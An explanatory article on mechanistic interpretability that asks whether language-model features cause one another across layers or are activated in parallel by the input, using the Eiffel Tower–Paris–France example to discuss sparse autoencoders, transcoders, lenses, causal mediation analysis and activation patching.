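# Do Features in a Language Model Cause One Another Across Layers, or Does the Input Activate Each One Separately?

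## The Eiffel Tower example and how a transformer represents it

Language models predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a capable model predicts "France". Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce such predictions. Much of this work concerns features, which are directions in a model's internal activations that represent a property or concept and are active to some degree on a given input. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, features for the tower, Paris and France may all be active, often at successive layers of the network.

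Researchers have found parts of this representation in real models. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) searched a public collection of features for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, and found Eiffel Tower features at every layer the collection covers, between layer 3 and layer 27. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changes the tower's location from Paris to Rome as its running example. After the change, features at layers 18, 20 and 25 disappear from the graph of active features, and a feature for Italy appears at layer 17. The texts that most strongly activate the features that disappear contain phrases such as "Paris, France" and the name of the Louvre.

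Such lists don't show why one feature follows another. In a causal chain, the tower's name activates the Paris feature, which activates the France feature, much as a person might reason that the tower is in Paris and Paris is in France. In parallel activation, the tower's name activates both features by separate routes. Texts about the tower mention both Paris and France, so a model could easily learn to associate the tower with each. A model may also do some of both.

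A model with a chain works out the tower's country in steps, using the general fact that Paris is in France, which it could also use for the Louvre, while a model with parallel routes looks up the country as a stored fact about the tower. If a researcher replaces the Paris feature with Rome, the France feature should change to Italy in a chain but stay the same with parallel routes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

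A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el". At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. In Ministral-3-8B, a small open model from Mistral AI, this vector has 4,096 entries. At first, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. Every layer then reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

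A layer contains two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "of" can receive information from "Tower", but not the other way round. The MLP works within a single position, where it takes in the vector and computes another to add to it.

Louapre examined one Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of Llama and found that it activates most strongly on the token "el", the last fragment of "Eiffel". The model has to produce "France" several tokens later, at "of", so attention must carry information from the tower's name to that position. It could carry a representation of the tower, leaving the model to compute Paris and France at "of". Or the model could already have computed Paris, or even France, at the tower's name, and attention could carry that result.

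The way layers combine their results makes the order of events hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update as two additions. At one position, with x for the residual stream as it enters a layer:

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The next layer starts from x″ and does the same, so the vector entering layer 20 is the token's initial vector plus the output of every attention and MLP block in the layers below. What an earlier layer added stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it.

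Suppose that attention brings a tower vector to the final position at layer 8, an MLP adds a Paris vector at layer 12, and a France feature becomes active at layer 20 (the layer numbers are invented). The MLP at layer 20 receives a single sum that includes both vectors. Its France feature may respond to the Paris part or to the tower part, and either way an observer sees tower, then Paris, then France. The order of the layers can rule out some causal links, since a feature at layer 20 cannot have activated one at layer 12 during the same forward pass, but it cannot establish that an earlier feature activated a later one.

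### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The Paris feature is active when the residual stream has a sizeable component along the direction that represents Paris. A vector with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but models appear to represent far more concepts than that. They do this through superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps usually do little harm because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token. As a result of superposition, a single entry of the vector, or a single neuron in an MLP, tends to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers can't find the Paris feature by inspecting neurons one at a time.

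Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual way to recover the directions. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activation vectors from one place in the model. It turns each vector h into a much longer list of feature activations f, then rebuilds the original from that list:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

W, b, D and c are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards a close match between ĥ and h and penalises the total activation in f, which pushes most entries of f to zero. Each column of D is a feature direction, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation. The layer-15 feature that Louapre examined is number 21,576 in its dictionary and is active on 0.007% of tokens.

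Because the features come without names, a person or another language model gives each one a label, such as "Eiffel Tower", after looking at the texts that activate it most or the words it makes more likely. The label is an interpretation, so a feature labelled "Paris" might actually respond to French museums.

Researchers generally train a separate SAE for each layer, which makes it harder to tell how features in successive layers are related. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compares features in adjacent layers and reports that many pass through from the layer before. Others behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier features, and some become more specialised with depth. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) match features between layers by the angle between their directions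 to trace which persist, change or first appear. The Eiffel Tower features that Louapre found from layer 3 to layer 27 therefore need not represent a long series of computations. An early layer could write one vector that stays in the residual stream, and every later layer's SAE could detect it. Matching features by similarity also does not show that the earlier one produced the later one, since the same input can drive both.

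### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point. It gives no account of how the model computed that vector. Dunefsky and colleagues address the gap with the transcoder, a substitute for an MLP layer that has almost the same form as an SAE and a different training target. The SAE has to reproduce its own input. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and has to reproduce the MLP's output, again with few features active at a time. Its training loss is

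‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how heavily training penalises activity. A transcoder feature therefore has two directions, one that it reads (its encoder vector) and one that it writes (its decoder vector).

This makes the link between two features simple to calculate. If Paris is a transcoder feature in an early layer and France is one in a later layer, the direct contribution of Paris to France at the same position is

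(activation of Paris) × (decoder vector of Paris · encoder vector of France)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first factor depends on the prompt, but the second is fixed by the trained weights, so a researcher can see that the Paris feature connects to the France feature without running any text. The same product for an Eiffel Tower feature and the France feature would measure a direct route that skips Paris. Contributions that travel between positions need another term for the attention heads that carry them.

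Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, all small by present standards. In a blind comparison on the 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. They also found that they could read the connections without example inputs. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the input tokens with the largest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. However, these results describe the transcoders, which only approximate the MLP. Later work extends the idea to the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers at once, which creates further difficulties in telling chains from parallel routes.

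### Reading a hidden state as words

Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of compute. One quicker way to get an impression of what a residual-stream vector (often called a hidden state) contains is the logit lens. It applies the model's final step, the unembedding, to the hidden state at an intermediate layer. The unembedding turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such tools for non-experts, cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present, which may differ from what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and information they depend on may never reach the top of the list.

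The logit lens also assumes that early layers encode information the same way the last layer does. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that the encoding drifts between layers even where it seems to work. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It derives a correction from the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on the model's present and future output. The Jacobian lens gives meaningful readings at some earlier layers where the logit lens returns noise, but roughly the first third of the network remains unreadable.

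Patchscopes is a more flexible technique. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copy a hidden state from one run of a model into a second run, using a different prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. The second prompt might be "The largest city in x", with the copied state replacing the "x". The logit lens is a special case in which the copied state goes straight to the final layer. In one demonstration, they took the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and had the model describe it. From layers 1 and 2, the description was "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 4 gave a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 Diana herself. The model seems to process the name from the end backwards, incorporating more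 distant words at later layers.

Patchscopes cannot reliably show at which layer the model first represents France because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the second run keeps computing after the insertion and can add information that the copied state did not hold. If a state that represents only the tower is inserted into the prompt "The country of x is", the model may answer "France" because it works out the country during the second run. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for facts such as a country's currency, once through Patchscopes and once by giving it the original text and the question with no access to the hidden state. Patchscopes scored 31% on currencies and plain text 82%; averaged over six kinds of fact, the figures were 38% and 64%. Since the model can often answer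 these questions without the hidden state, a correct answer through Patchscopes is weak evidence about what the hidden state contains.

### A readout from Ministral

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a layer-by-layer logit-lens readout of Ministral-3-8B on a similar prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Through most of the first half of the network, the top tokens are largely unrelated fragments. At "of", where the model has to predict the city, "city" becomes the top token at layer 19 and "Paris" replaces it at layer 25. At "in", three tokens earlier in the prompt, "Paris" becomes the top token at an earlier layer.

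| Layers | Top token at "in" | Top token at "of" |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 | city | city |
| 22 | place | city |
| 23–24 | Paris | city |
| 25–31 | Paris | Paris |
| 32 | the | a run of underscores |
| 33–34 | Paris | Paris |

In the right-hand column, "city" appears six layers before "Paris". The model may be narrowing down from the category to the name, but "city" is also a word in the prompt, and its earlier appearance does not show that the model needed it to produce "Paris". Comparing the two columns also does not show whether attention copied Paris from "in" to "of" after layer 23 or the last position retrieved Paris from the tower's name independently, because the table would look the same in both cases.

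France is harder still to locate, because it is never the top token at any position. The closest top token is "French", at the second "the" in layer 33. France does appear in a finer analysis by He and colleagues, which splits the output vector for each word into shared components. A group of components associated with France already supports "Paris" when "Paris" first becomes the top token. However, these components come from the model's output vocabulary, and most city names have one for their country. For 17 of the 19 cities examined, the matching country is among the four strongest components. A hidden state that moved towards the word "Paris" for any reason would therefore also gain some of the France component. The answer to the prompt is also a city, so the model had no particular need to compute the country.

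For this readout, He and colleagues did not alter anything inside the model. They suggest that future work could test which layers causally support an answer by using activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run.

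## Causal chain, parallel activation and mixed cases defined

A patching experiment can provide evidence for or against a chain only if the two possibilities are defined exactly enough to imply different results, and "in steps" and "by separate routes" are not exact enough. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, provides better definitions. It divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Here the cause is the tower's name, the effect is the France feature and the possible mediator is the Paris feature.

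### The example as a causal model

Let E be 1 when the prompt names the Eiffel Tower and 0 when it names something else in the same place. Let P be the activation of the Paris feature and F the activation of the France feature. Two equations describe how they depend on one another:

P = g(E)

F = f(E, P)

In the first equation, the Paris feature depends on the tower's name. In the second, the France feature can depend on the tower's name, the Paris feature or both. Chains and parallel routes differ in the form of f.

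E = 0 requires a specific comparison prompt. If the Louvre replaces the tower, both features should stay active, which leaves no difference to explain. A landmark in Lyon should turn off the Paris feature but leave the France feature on. The Colosseum should turn off both, so it suits the question better. Any finding therefore holds for a particular pair of prompts. A model could look up the country of the Eiffel Tower directly and still work out the country of a lesser-known building in steps.

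Whether a route is "direct" also depends on the mediator P, since the term means only that the route avoids P. For example, the tower's name might activate a feature for the Seine, which might activate a feature for France. If P is the Paris feature, this two-step route counts as direct.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

F(e, p) is the activation of the France feature when a researcher sets E to e and P to p. For example, F(1, 0) is its activation when the prompt names the tower but an intervention has switched off the Paris feature. The model would not reach this state without an intervention, but F is still defined there. P(1) and P(0) are the Paris feature's activations without an intervention, when the prompt names the tower and when it does not.

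Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates originally from 2001, gives the standard definitions. In the notation used here, they are:

total effect = F(1, P(1)) − F(0, P(0))

natural direct effect = F(1, P(0)) − F(0, P(0))

natural indirect effect = F(0, P(1)) − F(0, P(0))

The total effect is the difference between the two prompts. For the direct effect, the prompt changes from the Colosseum to the tower while the Paris feature keeps the value it had under the Colosseum. For the indirect effect, the prompt stays on the Colosseum and only the Paris feature changes, to the value it would have had under the tower. In a pure causal chain, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect. In pure parallel activation, the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect equals the total effect.

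These effects are "natural" because the mediator takes a value that one of the two prompts would have produced. A researcher can also fix P at any value p and compare F(1, p) with F(0, p), which gives the controlled direct effect. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing P never removes the direct effect of the tower's name on F.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because a patient's mediator must take the value it would have had under a treatment the patient did not receive. As Pearl (2014) points out in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, nobody can go back and give the patient the other treatment to find that value. This is easier with a language model because a researcher can run it on both prompts, record the value of P in one run and impose it on the other. The remaining difficulty is imposing that value without disturbing anything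 else.

If f is linear, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. With P = αE and F = βE + γP, the direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ and the total is β + αγ. Features in real models usually have a threshold below which their activation is zero, so f is not linear and the two effects may not add up to the total.

### Four possible wirings

Suppose the Paris feature is active exactly when the prompt names the tower, so P = E. The table gives four possible forms of f and the values they produce.

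| Wiring | Formula | F(1,1) | F(1,0) | F(0,1) | F(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | F = P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallel | F = E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | F = max(0, 0.6P + 0.4E − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Redundant | F = min(1, P + E) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary prompts produce only F(1,1) and F(0,0), where E and P agree. The two middle columns show the cases where an intervention makes them differ. In the joint wiring, the France feature adds the signals from Paris and the tower and subtracts a threshold of 0.5, as the bias of a ReLU feature would. Paris alone barely exceeds the threshold, and the tower alone falls short of it. In the redundant wiring, either signal alone is enough to activate France fully.

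A researcher can measure what Paris contributes by adding the Paris feature to the Colosseum prompt and seeing how much France appears, or by removing it from the tower prompt and seeing how much France disappears. Both methods also apply to the direct signal from the tower.

| Wiring | Total effect | Add Paris | Remove Paris | Add direct signal | Remove direct signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
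| Parallel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding Paris gives the natural indirect effect, and adding the direct signal gives the natural direct effect. Adding and removing give the same answer for the chain and the parallel wiring, but not for the joint wiring. In the joint wiring, Paris accounts for 20% of the total effect when the researcher adds it and 100% when they remove it, while the direct signal accounts for 0% when added and 80% when removed.

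Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. Pearl separates the part of an effect that the mediator can explain by itself, which is the natural indirect effect, from the part that depends on the mediator, which is the total effect minus the natural direct effect. In his invented example, a training programme raises the pass rate in an exam by 46 percentage points, partly because students on the programme do more homework. The extra homework without the programme would produce only 7% of the gain, but 30.4% of the gain would vanish if the programme did not lead students to do more homework. The second share is larger because homework helps more when students are also on the programme.

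A natural direct effect of zero therefore does not prove that a model uses a pure chain. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level of zero, where the drug does nothing. Taking the drug still affects the patient. Similarly, the joint wiring has a natural direct effect of zero, but removing the direct signal eliminates 0.4 of the 0.5.

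Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the missing part a name. They write the total effect as the effect of adding the mediator alone, plus the effect of adding the direct signal alone, plus an interaction:

interaction = F(1,1) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(0,0)

The interaction is 0 for the chain and the parallel wiring, 0.4 for the joint wiring and −1 for the redundant one. A positive value means that the two signals strengthen each other, and a negative value means that they duplicate each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect, and they use "natural indirect effect" for the loss when a researcher removes the mediator.

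Interactions can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each contributes to an answer, once by adding the head's signal and once by removing it. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On a task of identifying which of two named people receives something, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These results are for heads, not features, but features have thresholds too, and prompts about the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower differ by more than whether a word is singular or plural. It is therefore safer to expect interactions in the Eiffel Tower case than to assume that the direct and indirect shares add up to 100%.

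### Redundant and backup routes

When the routes are redundant, either test alone can mislead, so a researcher needs both to recognise the redundancy. Removing the Paris feature leaves the France feature unchanged, as in the parallel wiring. Adding the Paris feature to the Colosseum prompt makes the France feature fully active, as in the chain.

Even together, the two tests cannot distinguish redundant wiring from a backup route. Philosophers of causation discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it, so removing her throw does not change the outcome, even though her rock broke the bottle. In the same way, the Paris feature might activate France while a direct route from the tower stays inactive unless Paris is missing. The formula F = P + (1 − P)E describes such a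 backup and produces the same four values as the redundant wiring.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, separate the two by holding the possible backup in its original state while they remove the main cause. If the direct route was inactive in the original run, it stays inactive, and removing Paris also removes France. If it was already active, France stays on. They tried this on GPT-2 small, in which some attention heads copy the right name into the answer and backup heads do so when those fail. When they removed heads without fixing anything, the backups seemed more important than the main heads. Removing the backups reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong one by 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the main heads. When they averaged over runs that also held other heads fixed, the order reversed, with reductions of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60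 for the backups. So if France survives the loss of Paris, the model can do without Paris, but it may still have used Paris in the original run.

### Longer chains

Real networks have more than one possible mediator. Suppose a feature C for "French city" responds to both the tower and Paris, and France responds to the tower, Paris and C. To measure the route from the tower through Paris and C to France, a researcher has to let Paris influence C while blocking its direct influence on France. No single value of Paris can do this, because C has to receive its active value and France its inactive value.

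Pearl's solution, the path-specific effect, changes the inputs of each equation separately. C receives the Paris activation from the tower prompt. France receives the resulting value of C, but its other inputs keep their values from the Colosseum prompt. This method switches off connections between variables and leaves the variables free to change, so it can isolate a route of any length. In a transformer, that means changing what one component receives from another, which takes more work than overwriting a feature everywhere.

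### Does the input cause everything anyway?

One could object that the distinction is empty. A language model's forward pass is a fixed function of its input, so the prompt causes every activation in it, including both Paris and France. In the example, substituting P = E into the chain's formula, F = P, gives F = E, which is the formula for parallel activation.

The algebra is right, but the disagreement is about the route by which the prompt activates France. The two wirings give the same result for every prompt in the example but different results for F(1,0) and F(0,1), and those values determine what happens when someone edits the model's representation of Paris.

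The same issue arises in employment law. If an employer hires fewer women than men, the employer may be reacting to gender itself, or only to differences in education that gender has caused. Gender is the initial cause either way, and the hiring gap can be equally large. But concealing applicants' gender would remove the gap only in the first case. Pearl uses this example to show that the distinction between direct and indirect effects has practical consequences. Similarly, someone who wants to change what a language model infers from the tower's location needs to know whether the France feature depends on the Paris feature.

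### Patterns that resemble a chain

If the Paris features at layers 10 and 15 are one vector persisting in the residual stream, ablating the feature at layer 10 will probably also remove it at layer 15. That is a causal dependence, but it shows only that the vector persisted. Later layers may also read the Paris direction and write more of it, which amplifies the feature without producing a different one. A step from Paris to France requires a component that reads the Paris direction and writes a substantially different one. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, the France feature cannot just be a stronger copy of the Paris feature.

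Several layers can also compute one feature together, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. Suppose layers 12, 13 and 14 each respond to the tower by writing a third of the France vector. The France feature then grows from layer to layer, and SAEs trained on separate layers might list three France features. None of these layers uses what the others wrote, so they act like parts of one wide MLP. Removing layer 12's contribution would weaken the feature at layer 14, as if the earlier feature had helped cause the later one, but layers 13 and 14 would still write the same amounts as before.

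Overlapping directions are harder to classify. If the cosine similarity between the Paris and France directions is 0.3, writing a Paris vector of length 10 also adds 3 units along the France direction. A France feature with a threshold below 3 then becomes active before any later component acts. Replacing Paris with Rome would remove those 3 units, so an intervention would show the same dependence as in a chain. The country components that He and colleagues found in Ministral's output vectors for city names are a similar case. Whether such overlap counts as a chain is partly a matter of taste. The model does store a link between the city and its country, but in the angle between two directions rather than in the weights of a later layer. The test for a separate step is whether the France feature rises only after a later component has acted.

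The France feature may also become active before the Paris feature. If France is active at layer 10 and Paris first becomes active at layer 15 of the same position, that Paris feature cannot have activated France. The tower may have activated each directly, or France may have helped activate Paris by narrowing down the candidates, reversing the chain. Some experiments do find that later answers in a chain can be decoded at earlier layers than the answers that precede them. However, a feature can start to have an effect at an earlier layer than the one where it becomes detectable. A Paris signal too weak for the SAE to register could already be present at layer 8. Or a Paris feature at the tower's name could activate France at the end of the prompt, with no Paris feature at that last position until a later layer.

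### Why observation leaves the wiring open

As long as P = E, a researcher who only watches the model sees just F(1,1) and F(0,0). F(1,1) is 1 and F(0,0) is 0 for the chain, for parallel activation and for redundant routes, so collecting more prompts of the same type doesn't help tell them apart.

Other prompts do separate the tower from Paris. A sentence about the Louvre involves Paris but not the tower, and the France feature is presumably active there too. This may not measure F(0,1), however, because the Louvre may have its own direct route to France. A sentence that contains the word "Paris" is only slightly better. It can show that the model is able to get from the city to the country, an ability a chain could use, but not that the model uses this ability when it reads about the tower.

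Statistical controls have a related problem. A researcher could select texts in which the Paris feature is equally active and check whether the tower's name still predicts France. As Pearl explains, this adjustment only matches cases with equal values of the mediator and leaves the routes through it in place. If other words in the text, such as "Seine" or "Macron", affect both Paris and France, the matching can also create misleading correlations.

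Observational methods remain attractive because they need little compute and can cover thousands of features. Two of them link features across layers, and both come with interventions that show how reliable such links are.

### Links from similar directions

Laptev and colleagues matched feature directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature in the residual stream after a given layer, they found the most similar feature in the stream before the layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output. A close match only with the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature along. A close match only with the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it. Close matches with both the earlier stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. Some features have no close match.

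This method works well for finding persistence but not for finding chains. If Paris and France point in very different directions, a France feature that an MLP computes from Paris will match the MLP's output and not the earlier Paris feature. The method would correctly classify France as new at that layer, but it would not show what the MLP computed it from.

The links that Laptev and colleagues' method finds reflect some causation. For features at layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed the matching predecessor and checked whether the feature disappeared. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. In most cases, though, they had to remove every active predecessor to switch the feature off, and removing one had less effect when others were active. We would expect this if joint or redundant routes activated the feature. Some features remained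 active with no matching predecessor left, which they attribute to causal connections that their method misses, such as those between different tokens.

An example from Laptev and colleagues resembles the overlap problem. Earlier research had found that strongly amplifying a layer 12 feature labeled "London" made the model write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues traced the feature backwards and found that its matches in earlier layers concerned fashion. The label therefore seems to have covered only part of what the direction represents, so a causal diagram with a single variable called London would have been wrong.

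### Links from features that activate together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) link features by their activity instead of their direction. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions about the capital, currency and language of ten countries, including France. In each prompt, they kept the five most active SAE features at every token and linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the tokens correlated above 0.9. After they discarded features active on more than 1% of all text, the links formed clusters, some corresponding to a country and others to a relation such as "capital city".

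Eight of the ten country clusters start in the first layer, while most relation clusters occupy only the last quarter to half of the network. These prompts name the country outright, so a China feature in the first layer may represent little more than the word "China". The order of the layers therefore may not show that the model identifies the country first and then works out what the prompt asks about it. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model has to retrieve France from something else, so there is no reason to expect a France feature that early.

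A correlation above 0.9 is also consistent with several causal structures. A vector that persists in the residual stream produces such a correlation automatically, and parallel Paris and France features would too if the tower's name activated both at the same tokens. But if the model represents Paris at the tower's name and uses it to activate France at the end of the prompt, the two features are active at different tokens, so their correlation would be low and the method would miss a causal chain.

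The interventions are more informative. Deng and colleagues removed whole clusters while the model answered a question about the capital of China. The model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%.

| Cluster removed | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Beijing 97% |
| China | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% |
| Capital city | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |

Without the China cluster, the model still names a capital, but of the wrong country. Without the capital cluster, it no longer names a capital, though words related to China remain among its most likely outputs. When Deng and colleagues replaced the country cluster, by removing the one for the country in the prompt and amplifying the one for a different country, the model gave the matching answer in 96% of cases. Replacing the relation cluster worked in 93% of cases, and replacing both worked in 90%. When they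 manipulated only the most influential feature of each cluster, the rates were lower, at 83%, 83% and 75%.

Some of this success comes from selection. Deng and colleagues chose the country and relation clusters partly by looking for those whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way, so it's not surprising that removing the chosen China cluster leads to other capitals. They also tuned the amplification strength to maximize the success rate. The replacement results are harder to dismiss because they came from questions worded differently from those that produced the clusters.

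The results suggest a joint dependence, in which "Beijing" requires both a country and a relation. They also suggest that the capital cluster does not need the China cluster, because the model still produces capitals without it. They do not show whether an early China feature activated the later ones or the word "China" activated each of them separately, because Deng and colleagues removed features from many layers at once and measured the change in the model's answer. To find out, they would have had to change a feature in one layer and measure the features in later layers.

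## What activation patching and ablation can show

Researchers can change a feature by activation patching, which copies in a value from another run of the model, or by ablation, which removes the original value. Either method can show that a Paris feature affects a France feature. The result depends on how much of the activation they change, what they replace it with and what they measure afterwards.

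### A patch, step by step

Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", which a capable model completes with "France" and "Italy". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure. On this pair it would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
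2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the result for comparison.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position, such as layer 10 at the last token of "Colosseum", overwrite the activation with the one saved from layer 10 at "Tower".
4. Let the later layers compute as usual and measure what has changed.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The positions in the two prompts should correspond, which is easiest when both prompts have the same number of tokens. Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens and "Eiffel" into three, and "Tower" adds a fourth, so the two names are equally long.

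The usual measure is the model's score for "France" minus its score for "Italy". If d is that difference, the share of the total effect that the patch reproduces is

(d after the patch − d for the Colosseum) / (d for the Eiffel Tower − d for the Colosseum)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model answers as it would if the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower.

This measure tracks the output word, but the question is about the France feature. The model might raise the score of "France" without using that feature, or later layers might restore the word's score after the feature has disappeared. A researcher therefore also needs to record the activations of the France and Italy features in the layers after the patch.

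Patching reveals only the parts of the model that treat the two prompts differently. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the prompts name different landmarks, patching locates the processing of landmarks, whereas if one prompt says "city of" and the other says "country of", it locates the part that selects which fact to recall. Patching between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts doesn't reveal anything they share, such as a general tendency to answer with a country.

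### Why copying the whole state settles nothing

*PatchLens* demonstrates patching on a very similar pair. Without patching, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The replacement state comes from layer 20 at the token "Tower", where the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the same layer of the Colosseum run changes the model's answer to "Paris".

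The copied state contained everything the model had computed at "Tower" by layer 20, including the tower's identity and apparently both its city and country. The later layers could have read Paris from the state or looked it up again from the tower's identity. The demonstration also tests which city the model names and does not measure a France feature, so it is compatible with a chain, parallel activation or any mixture of the two.

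Copying more of the layer doesn't help show whether the Paris feature causes the France feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying the states at every position of one layer changes the output by exactly the total effect of changing the prompt. Each layer reads only the states from the previous layer, so once those states all come from the Eiffel Tower run, the rest of the model computes what it would have computed on the Eiffel Tower prompt. This is true at both layer 5 and layer 15, however the Paris and France features are connected.

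Copying the state at a single position is more informative, because it shows where the relevant information is. If the patch works at "Tower" up to layer 15 and at "of" from layer 20, attention has probably moved information from "Tower" to "of" between those layers. That information could be about the tower, Paris or France. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because a run that mixes two prompts can shift the output by more than the full difference between them. On a movie-review task in Pythia-410m, a small open model, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at two words and got about 120% of the total effect.

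### Replacing Paris with Rome

The informative experiment leaves the tower alone and changes only the city. Let h be the residual stream on the Eiffel Tower prompt, p the activation of the Paris feature there, and r the activation of the Rome feature on the Colosseum prompt. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − p · (Paris direction) + r · (Rome direction)

and lets the later layers continue. A chain should turn France into Italy, and parallel activation should leave France in place. Researchers have made the same kind of swap with Texas and California in a question about state capitals.

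The mixed cases have their own signatures. Suppose that Italy depends on Rome and the Colosseum in the same way that France depends on Paris and the Eiffel Tower. The formulas for the four wirings then give these activations after the swap:

| Wiring | France feature | Italy feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 1 |
| Parallel | 1 | 0 |
| Joint | 0 | 0.1 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 |

A researcher can tell all four rows apart, but only by measuring both features. In the redundant wiring, both country features are fully active, and the output word depends on which one influences the last layers more. Someone who looked only at the word could mistake this wiring for a chain if the model answered "Italy" and for parallel routes if it answered "France".

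The swap also has to happen at the right point. If it comes before the model has retrieved Paris, a later layer may still write Paris from the tower's name, leaving both cities represented. If it comes after the model has computed France, France will stay active even if Paris caused it. Paris may also be represented at both "Tower" and "of", so changing it at one token leaves it at the other. France staying active therefore counts against a chain only if Paris is gone from every layer and position where the France feature could have read it. Recording the Paris feature after the swap is an easy way to check.

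### Restoring and inserting

The direction of copying also determines what the experiment tests. Here the Eiffel Tower run is the "clean" run and the Colosseum run is the "corrupted" one. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from corrupted to clean is called noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the answer. For the Paris feature, these are the adding and removing tests, which disagree whenever the effect requires several features together or any one of several can produce it.

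Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the word "Peace" are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't help while "Peace" is still a random word, but restoring the neuron's output is enough because the neuron computed it from the intact prompt.

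Copying the France feature from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run may well produce "France". But the model had both the tower and Paris available when it computed that feature, so the result doesn't show which of them it used.
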